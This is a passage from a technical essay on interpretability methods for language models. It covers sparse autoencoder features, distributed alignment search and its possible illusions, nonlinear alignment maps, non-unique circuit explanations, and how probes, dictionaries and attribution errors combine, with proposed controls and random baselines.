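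The effect is usually small, however. About half of the features in their breakdown by type of word stand for ordinary nouns. Deleting one of these lowered the noun's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6%, and only 13% of the deletions moved the logit by more than 0.1. Deleting a digit feature had a much larger effect, lowering the logit by 0.52 on average. So even a feature with an unmistakable name often carries only a fraction of the model's information about that word. Single-word features also become more common in wider dictionaries, so enlarging a dictionary may produce more splitting.

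Cho and colleagues found that the type of dictionary also matters. With Llama Scope, a word returned to near its old rank after deletion 96 to 98% of the time, which suggests that other features or later layers made up for the loss. With Gemma Scope, the damage was more lasting. Changing the activation function did not explain the difference, and Cho and colleagues suspect the way the dictionaries were trained. MIB used the same two collections, but its dictionaries did not do consistently worse in Llama than in Gemma. For the answer position, they trailed raw dimensions by 8 and 14 points in Llama and by 12 and 9 points in Gemma.

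Many features are not about words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights to work out which tokens each feature promotes. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in both spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. I would not put much weight on that figure by itself, because Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each of the three measures at its median in one layer. At that layer, at most half of the features could pass, and one in eight would pass if the measures were unrelated.

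Liu and Deng's deletion test is more convincing. They compared the effect of removing a feature that had passed their earlier test with the effect of removing a similarly strong feature that had not. The feature that had passed, which they call semantic, had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88 to 100% of pairs, typically 0.8 to 7.1 logits against 0.02 to 0.13. These effects are much larger than those Cho and colleagues found, partly because Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most strongly. Features that fail the earlier test may still do something useful, such as changing what an attention head in the next layer attends to. Features for the position of an answer probably do this, since a later head has to use the position to find the right letter.

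Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which stand for fixed information such as the country of a city, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. They deleted each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features of either kind shifted the logits in one consistent direction. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

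A perfect pointer would produce scattered effects, though. A feature that held only "second option" would raise the logit for B in one question and R in another, so its effect would look inconsistent even though its role never changed. An interchange intervention can identify such a feature, because the algorithm predicts a different answer for each pair of inputs. Hoang and colleagues also chose the two groups differently, picking value-like features with a mask trained on interventions and pointer-like features by how regularly they were active during a task. This could explain some of the difference in effects.

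### How fair the comparison is

Defenders of dictionaries can fairly object that DAS, unlike an autoencoder, is trained on the variable it has to find. Mueller and colleagues accept this and treat DAS as an upper reference point. But the objection doesn't apply to the comparison with raw dimensions, because the masks over raw dimensions were learned from the same examples as the masks over dictionary features, and the raw dimensions had no training of their own to make them meaningful.

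The small training set for the colour questions, about 100 examples, may have lowered the dictionaries' scores somewhat, because a mask over a dictionary has many more entries to learn. But the dictionaries trailed by about as much on the science questions, which have over 2,000 training examples. Mueller and colleagues did not thoroughly tune the training settings for any method, so some of these gaps may shrink.

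The test may also use the wrong variable. If the model divides a problem differently from a person, a dictionary that describes the model faithfully would fail a test based on the person's algorithm. This is a good defence of the dictionary for the carry, but a weaker one for the answer position, where DAS found a subspace that behaved as predicted in up to 93% of cases, unless DAS created that match rather than discovering it.

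Newer dictionaries might do better. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, so the general features in the smallest one have to work without the narrow ones, which should reduce absorption. The Matryoshka dictionary that Hoang and colleagues tested still needed 3,654 features for a city's country, more than the TopK one, and its features' effects on the output were no more consistent. The number of features doesn't show whether it separates the country from the continent more cleanly.

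To show what limits dictionaries, the benchmark could add an entry to the mask that swaps the reconstruction error along with the selected features. If the score for the answer position then rose to the level of the raw dimensions, the missing information would be in the error, and more accurate dictionaries should help. If the score hardly changed, the features themselves would be combining position with something else. The benchmark could also report accuracy with at most 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 features. A dictionary that reached 60% with ten features would be more useful for understanding the model than one that reached 70% with three thousand.

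## How an alignment between algorithm and network can mislead

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace of a network's activations where swapping values between inputs changes the network's answer as an algorithm predicts. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, does not guarantee that the network normally uses this subspace. The swap may activate a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, or the search may be so flexible that it supplies the algorithm instead of finding it in the network. Even if the match is genuine, other algorithms may match the network equally well.

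### A swap that opens an unused pathway

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. The second would change the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input. Neither coordinate helps the model use the concept. Now take $(1, 0)$ as the base and $(-1, 0)$ as the source, and swap the component along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

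$$a' = a_b + (v \cdot a_s - v \cdot a_b)\,v = (1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, -1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, or 1 if we exchange base and source, so the output changes to follow the source's concept. A search based only on outputs would favour this diagonal. Swapping either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, would have no effect.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a small network with this flaw. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Because $h_2$ is 0, the output comes entirely from $h_3$. But if $x$ is 1 and the source input is −1, replacing the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the source's gives $(0, -1, 1)$ and an output of −1, the same output as swapping $h_3$.

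The neurons of a transformer's MLP layer are a likely place for a misleading alignment. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each of these layers, and their activations pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on later layers. A concept present in the residual stream will usually influence some of those dimensions. Other combinations of neurons can write to the direction that later layers read, even if they never do so on the task being studied. A search for an alignment can add one of these combinations to a dimension that the concept influences but that has no effect.

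Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification. For example, a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should add "Mary". Earlier circuit work had found heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, which later heads use to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

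The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead in logits over the wrong name. At 100%, the average lead is zero, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects later computation | 14% | 128% |
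| Only the remaining part | 0% | 14% |

For the residual stream, the third row uses the part of the direction that three of the later heads can read through their queries. The MLP direction follows the same pattern as the two-coordinate example. Swapping it has a sizeable effect, but swapping the whole MLP activation slightly favours the correct name, and most of the effect disappears when the part that no later component can read is removed. In the residual stream, all the swaps except the last one agree.

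Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names and templates. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that the direction does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

The paper found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect vanished without the unread part of that direction. The paper suggests this explains why ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The edit presumably opens an unused pathway there.

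### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the MLP direction reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Their own study of Alpaca found IIA values around 85% even in new settings. They also distrust the measure in the table, because lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% even though the answer stays the same.

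The criticism of the measure is fair, because several components usually share a signal, and one of them could be important without being able to change the answer on its own. But Makelov and colleagues reasonably reply that an experimenter who relied on logit differences, as much circuit work does, could easily take the 47% as a discovery.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the Eiffel Tower experiment. DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. The only algorithm it had to match was "return the source's answer", which fits any model that gives that answer. Such a direction would probably not work for other facts, so it is weak evidence of what DAS finds when used properly.

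They also argue that the check for unread parts is faulty because it rejects the third value in the small network, even though the network plainly uses it. In their calculation, a swap that should raise the output from 1 to 5 raises it only to 1.8 once the unread part of the direction is removed. However, they do not rescale the shortened direction to length one, as a swap along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third value passes, although they say in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse.

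The check still can't identify the bad direction in this network. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so the part of any direction that affects the output points the same way, and the misleading diagonal also passes after rescaling. In GPT-2 Small, the part that affects the output has 768 dimensions, so the check can separate good directions from bad ones, and it agrees with the result of swapping the whole MLP.

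The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. In the two-coordinate example, the diagonals $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ both carry the concept, and their effects on the output cancel. We could say the network has two active pathways and a swap along one breaks the balance. Wu and colleagues would consider this a fact about the network that a good method should discover. Makelov and colleagues admit that, in their small network, rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. But in a transformer, they expect such a direction in nearly every MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. It would be odd if all those MLPs contained pathways that cancel, especially given the result with random weights.

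In practice, the two groups agree on where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream at layer 8 and 4% in the MLP neurons. It is safest to search in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at that token has to pass through it. A search inside a component should also include swapping the whole component and repeating the swap without the unread part.

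Identifying the components that write to and read from the direction also helps. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78. They also confirmed that the heads known to produce the signal write to the DAS direction. These results link the subspace to the circuit without relying on the swap that DAS was trained to perform.

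### A map that contains the algorithm

DAS can only rotate an activation before swapping some of its coordinates. The theory of causal abstraction has no such restriction. It would also allow a nonlinear map, as long as the map is invertible, so that we can return to an ordinary activation after the swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

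- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to assign one neuron to each of the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
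- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

All but the last of these assumptions are mild for a large language model. The second holds almost surely for randomly initialised transformers if we ignore rounding.

The carry example shows why the theorem is true. Since the activation still identifies the input, a map $\phi$ can turn it into new coordinates that each identify the whole input. We assign one coordinate to the carry and leave another unassigned. To test the carry, we take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source and swap the carry's coordinate. The result is a mixture:

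$$(\text{carry coordinate},\ \text{spare coordinate}) = (\text{"30 + 47"},\ \text{"17 + 25"})$$

No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ turns it into. We work out that the algorithm would answer 32 and pick an activation that makes the later layers do the same. Because there are countably many mixtures and uncountably many suitable activations, we can give each mixture its own activation and keep the map invertible.

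The IIA is then 100%, but the network never had to compute a carry, because we put the algorithm into $\phi^{-1}$ ourselves. We could do the same for an algorithm that looks up every sum in a table.

Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network and returned to the task of checking whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With a rotation, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer of their trained network, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The drop had seemed to show where the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate, but that conclusion depends on allowing only linear maps.

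The nonlinear map also reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. But IIA stayed near 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object until the final step. Further tests suggested that the information was available but the map was too small to use it.

For indirect object identification, the algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The nonlinear map reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia models with random weights and 31 to 410 million parameters. These random models cannot do the task, so the theorem, which assumes a network that gives correct answers, does not cover them. The algorithm could also be aligned, though less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

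As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a high IIA. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

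### Choosing how complex the map may be

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, a perfect IIA is no evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes. The debate over how powerful to make probes raised the same problem and never settled it.

The linear restriction still allows some curved representations. Llama, for example, places sums on circles, each of which lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace that a rotation can isolate. But other studies have found information that does not seem to be stored linearly at all.

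One reply is to test whether the map generalises. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, because it needs a separate entry for every combination of inputs. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on indirect object identification when the new test sentences used names from training, but their learned map failed when the names were new. Tests of a flexible map should therefore hold out whole categories, such as names, and not only individual sentences.

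Testing whether the map generalises solves only part of the problem, however. Suppose an activation contains both numbers in a sum but the network never computes a carry. A nonlinear map could learn to add the ones digits and check whether the result is at least 10. It would work on new sums because it had learned the carry rule itself, so the high IIA would still reflect the map's computation rather than the network's.

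Another reply is to prefer simple maps. Results during training support this, since the simplest maps succeed only once the model can do the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task.

We can combine the two replies by running the same search on the trained network and on a randomly initialised copy, with the same kind of map and the same held-out names. If both reach 100%, as with the eight-layer map in Pythia, the score is not evidence of anything the model learned. If only the trained network scores well, the map alone cannot explain the score. This comparison would be useful for the nonlinear extension of DAS from the BlackboxNLP shared task, because either a better subspace or a more powerful map could explain its higher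 scores.

### Several explanations for one network

A simple map can also leave us with several algorithms to choose from. A small example is a network for exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose its last hidden layer has two neurons, and the network answers "true" if its output exceeds 0.5:

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output, $3h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
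| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both true | 2 | 3 | 0 |

XOR means "at least one, but not both". $h_1$ stands for "at least one" if we set its threshold between 0 and 1, and for "both" if we set it between 1 and 2. $h_2$ can also stand for either, given suitable thresholds. So we can say that $h_1$ computes "at least one" and $h_2$ computes "both", or the reverse, and either description fits all the activations.

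An interchange intervention can decide between the two descriptions. If the base has one true input and the source has two, replacing the base's $h_1$ with the source's gives an output of $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 1 = 4$, so the answer is still "true". This is correct if $h_1$ means "at least one". If it meant "both", the answer should have changed to "false".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests usually leave a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every possibility. Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they labelled the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", in every way that fitted the activations.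 They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and testing where the network might hold each algorithm's intermediate variables. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for both algorithms. So perfect agreement under interchange interventions did not show which algorithm the network used or where it held the variables.

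The problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. These figures exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues skipped the denser circuits to save computation.

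I don't think all of these explanations are serious rivals. Two circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. If one layer computes a variable and the next passes it on, an alignment with either layer is correct. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which seems too strict in such cases. It is harder to dismiss their finding that two different algorithms both had perfect alignments.

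XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways for an explanation to be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. Language models perform far more tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations further, but they also have many more places where a variable could be represented. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The full network has at least as many, because each of these circuits can be attached to the intact earlier layers.

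Choosing the smallest circuit would not solve this problem, because sparsity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. A difference of one neuron is also a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. They also consider the more pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That may be enough for correcting a model's answers, but not for knowing how the model will behave on a new kind of input, because two algorithms that give the same outputs on every tested input can differ on new ones.

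The best way to choose between candidate algorithms is also to test them on new inputs where their predictions differ. Feucht and colleagues did this by patching from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, which showed that Llama's subspace held a sum and not a month. Such a test can narrow a list of plausible algorithms, but it won't rule out ones that nobody has thought of.

### What a well-tested alignment supports

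Suppose that DAS finds a subspace for the carry in a model's residual stream, with an IIA of 95% on held-out sums that need the carry to change. Suppose also that the map is a rotation, that the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model does no better than chance, and that rival algorithms do much worse on sums chosen to separate them. We would have good evidence that later layers use this subspace as the carry when the model adds numbers of this kind, and we could predict the model's answer after changing the subspace. The model might still keep another copy of the carry elsewhere, or it might have memorised which digits produce one. To find out, we could trace which heads and MLPs write to the subspace, with good reason to expect that they take part in the addition.

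## Whether combined methods correct or inherit each other's errors

Researchers combine interpretability methods either in a chain or as a cross-check. In a chain, each step works on the output of the step before it, so errors tend to accumulate. Palit and colleagues built a chain for toxicity, using a probe to set the target, a dictionary to supply the units and attribution to draw the links between them. In a cross-check, separate methods test the same claim, which can catch errors, but only if the methods make different mistakes. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction from labelled reviews and a sentiment circuit by working backwards from the output, then measured how much of the circuit's signal lay along the direction.

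### The arithmetic of combined errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe direction captures 90% of what matters about a concept, the dictionary features 80% and the attribution step 85%. If the losses are independent, the chain keeps

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 \approx 0.61$$

so three fairly good steps lose almost two fifths of what matters. If all three steps fail on the same difficult cases, the chain keeps 80%, as much as its worst step. If they fail on entirely different cases, the losses of 10%, 20% and 15% add up and only 55% remains.

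Errors already compound within an attribution graph. If error nodes supply 15% of the input to every feature, tracing back four steps accounts for $0.85^4$, or about 52%, of the target. Adding the errors back as constants corrects the output but leaves the other 48% unexplained.

A probe that measures the wrong concept does more damage than a step that loses some information. If the toxicity probe responds to offensive words, even a perfect dictionary and perfect attribution will explain the detection of offensive words rather than toxicity. The later steps can also reveal the mistake, as they did in the toxicity study, where the features behind the score turned out to respond to insults and slurs. But this only helps if someone treats the later steps as evidence about the earlier ones.

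For a cross-check, suppose that each of two methods passes 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false claims pass both. If both methods rely on the same flawed data, up to 20% can pass both, and the second method has added nothing. With a correlation of $\rho$ between their mistakes and a pass rate of $p$ for each, the share is

$$P(\text{both pass} \mid \text{false}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

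A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the rate for independent methods.

How much to believe a result that two methods agree on depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each method passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. A claim that passes one method has an 82% chance of being true. If it also passes an independent second method, the chance rises to 95%, but if the second method always agrees with the first, it stays at 82%. Requiring claims to pass two independent methods would also reject 19% of the true ones.

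### How methods come to agree on a false claim

The most obvious error that combined methods can share comes from their contrast examples. Before Smith and colleagues corrected their harmful-intent data, a probe, a difference in means and a dictionary feature could all have relied on the question marks in the harmless set while seeming to detect harmful intent. Testing them on harmful questions from another source would have exposed the error. A steering test might have exposed it too, since adding a question-mark direction shouldn't make a model refuse.

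Methods that share the assumption of linearity can all fail to detect a concept that is present. For example, a concept might be present at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and absent at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, with all four activations equally common. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the difference in means is zero. Logistic regression learns weights of zero, and every direction has an AUROC of 0.5. A dictionary with one feature for each end of each axis would reconstruct the activations perfectly, yet no single feature would predict the concept. But the product of the two coordinates is $1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, and an MLP can compute that product.

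A shared dictionary can also produce false agreement. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the feature for European cities is inactive on "Paris" because a more specific feature activates instead. A probe on the European-cities feature alone would suggest that the model doesn't represent Paris as European, and an attribution graph built from the same dictionary would also lack that node. A different dictionary might show it. Cho and colleagues recommend treating the type of dictionary as an experimental variable, and their own results varied with the dictionary. When they detected single-word features by activation, these were 46 times as common in Gemma Scope as in Llama Scope, for models of similar size. When they searched by direction instead, they found 2,872 such features in Llama Scope. They attribute the near-absence under activation-based detection to a conversion step that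 changes Llama Scope's activations.

A wrong human label can distort the interpretation of several results, because a researcher may use the same label for all of them. Suppose a feature responds to suspicious characters in novels, but someone reads the examples that activate it most strongly and names it "deception". A probe trained on fictional lies will probably correlate with this feature, and an attribution graph for a fictional lie will probably contain it. Both results seem to confirm the label, but neither tests whether the feature would respond to a lie in a business email. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a real case from 2021, in which researchers had found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

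Results can also agree because they come from the same network. The three refusal vectors had similar circuits, but all three acted through the same later layers, so the similarity doesn't amount to three independent confirmations.

### Control tasks for probes

A powerful enough probe can learn a task from almost any activations that identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this called selectivity. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 tags. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only learn these random tags by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

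| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and almost 22 on the random one, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A chain that starts from the layer with the highest probe accuracy may therefore start where words are easiest to identify.

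High accuracy on a control task doesn't always mean the probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word's identity, which the model's representations contain, so a high score may partly reflect how easily the word can be read from them.

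Newer studies design controls to test for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes did better than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

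None of these controls would have caught the problem with the question marks. A probe that reads punctuation gets the real labels right and fails on random ones, so it would look highly selective. Selectivity also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were at least 99.97% accurate, while their controls stayed at 50%. Yet *Refit the Probe* mainly argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information. A refitted probe may still find the information in what remains, as the example with correlated noise showed.

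### Random baselines for dictionaries

Reconstruction error is the easiest loss to measure in a dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and their best designs left 11 to 20% of the variance unexplained. But good reconstruction is not evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. The researchers also generated 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, and gave each of four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

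Researchers have no list of the true features in a real model, so they rely on indirect measures such as how well a language model can describe a feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether this measure depends on what a model has learned. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated that feature.

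In the largest model, the scores of feature descriptions for trained and random weights overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a fresh random vector in place of each word. The scores fell to near chance, which suggests that the descriptions had captured something real about the text. The scores for trained and random weights probably overlapped because random weights still turn the same word into similar vectors. A dictionary can therefore contain an accurately described feature for "Tuesday" even when the model has learned nothing.

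Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with another measure, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while features of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. They conclude that high average scores for descriptions are not enough to show that dictionaries learn something from trained models, but they do not claim that dictionaries learn nothing from them.

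Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary. In one baseline, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for one design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing used the single best feature for each concept, and the edits changed facts about entities such as cities. The last row gives the score of a dictionary that contributes nothing.

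| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No contribution | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained dictionaries, but this holds only if one picks the best baseline separately for each measure. In their significance tests, the trained dictionaries came out ahead in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for edits.

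The edit scores are also easy to misread because, as in the earlier test on cities, an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. One frozen dictionary for Llama failed to train and still scored 0.485. Random directions improved on 0.5 by about a quarter as much as the trained dictionary did. In Gemma's layer 19, even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51, so the scores there match closely because everything tested failed.

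Soft-frozen directions are a less random baseline than they sound. Let $r$ be the starting direction and $c$ a concept direction perpendicular to it. The direction

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

is allowed, and its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given concept's exact direction, but it doesn't need the exact direction to be useful. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the edit score fell to 0.68.

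The probing result, in which random directions achieved 87% of the trained dictionary's gain over chance, is harder to dismiss. Among 73,728 features, some will separate almost any two groups of texts. So a feature that has a clear description and separates two classes has passed two tests that are both fairly easy to pass without learned features.

### Reasons for and against combining

Zhao and colleagues see the top-down and bottom-up approaches as complementary, and the best argument for this view is that the two approaches fail in different ways. They correct each other best when they use different evidence. For example, Makelov and colleagues found a direction by swapping activations, and it was similar to the one they calculated from what later heads respond to. Flawed examples in the swapping search are unlikely to have produced that match on their own.

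In the AI Frontiers essay, a researcher who works on representation engineering doubts that large models contain a detailed mechanism that people could understand. The essay compares these models to weather systems, which nobody predicts by following molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough to read would have to leave out the unusual cases where failures are most dangerous. The essay cites a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task. Those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. On this view, adding mechanism analysis to a good probe mostly adds errors.

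The argument about unusual cases is serious, and the 86-node grammar circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 is a good example. But the argument applies to top-down methods too. The shared sentiment direction that Du and colleagues found accounted for at most 30% of the squared difference between individual pairs of texts. The argument about terabytes is weaker, because an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to compress the whole model. Meteorologists also use physical laws at a scale between molecules and weather maps, which is close to what middle-out researchers attempt.

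Smith and colleagues argue for a more practical test. If dictionaries will eventually serve ambitious goals, they say, dictionaries should already let people do something new, on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability and tested against well-made baselines. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this orientation "pragmatic interpretability" in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and contrast it with an "ambitious" one that aims for complete understanding. A practical test measures the whole chain at once, so nobody has to estimate how the losses combine. But it doesn't show which step failed, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a method may succeed for reasons other than the expected ones.

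Marks agrees that strong baselines matter but would choose tasks where no available data isolate the behaviour of concern. For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguish a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it expects people to believe. A supervised probe can't be trusted there, and reading the features may be one of the few options left. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. When such cases do arise, the independent data needed for a cross-check will also be missing.

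### Controls for a combined study

The known errors suggest what a study that joins these methods should report:

- **What each step keeps, measured on the original model.** Tests on a dictionary's reconstruction alone can greatly overstate how much a probe relies on its features.
- **A control task built around the likeliest shortcut**, together with test examples from a source that played no part in finding the direction or the features.
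- **The same chain with a random target and with a random model.** The random direction should have the covariance of real activations. The random model matters because Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm even to networks with random weights.
- **Frozen dictionaries.** Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data, with several random seeds where possible, and reading the gap on each measure separately. Someone who uses a public dictionary can at least repeat the analysis with one from a different training recipe.
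- **The result without the dictionary.** Raw dimensions did better than dictionary features at isolating variables in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, so the step has to earn its place by making the result easier to understand.
- **Blind labels.** People who don't know the hypothesis should name the features, and the names should then predict when the features are active on new texts.

A study that relies on a cross-check should measure how often its methods make the same mistake. Researchers could run both methods on 1,000 claims they know to be false, such as claims about random directions. If each method passes 200 of them, about 40 should pass both by chance. If 150 pass both, the second method adds little. This test would probably make the methods look more independent than they are, because random directions don't contain the flaws of real data. For a harder test, researchers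 could plant a flaw in the data, such as a question mark added to every harmless prompt, and count how often a direction that follows the question marks passes both checks as "harmful intent".
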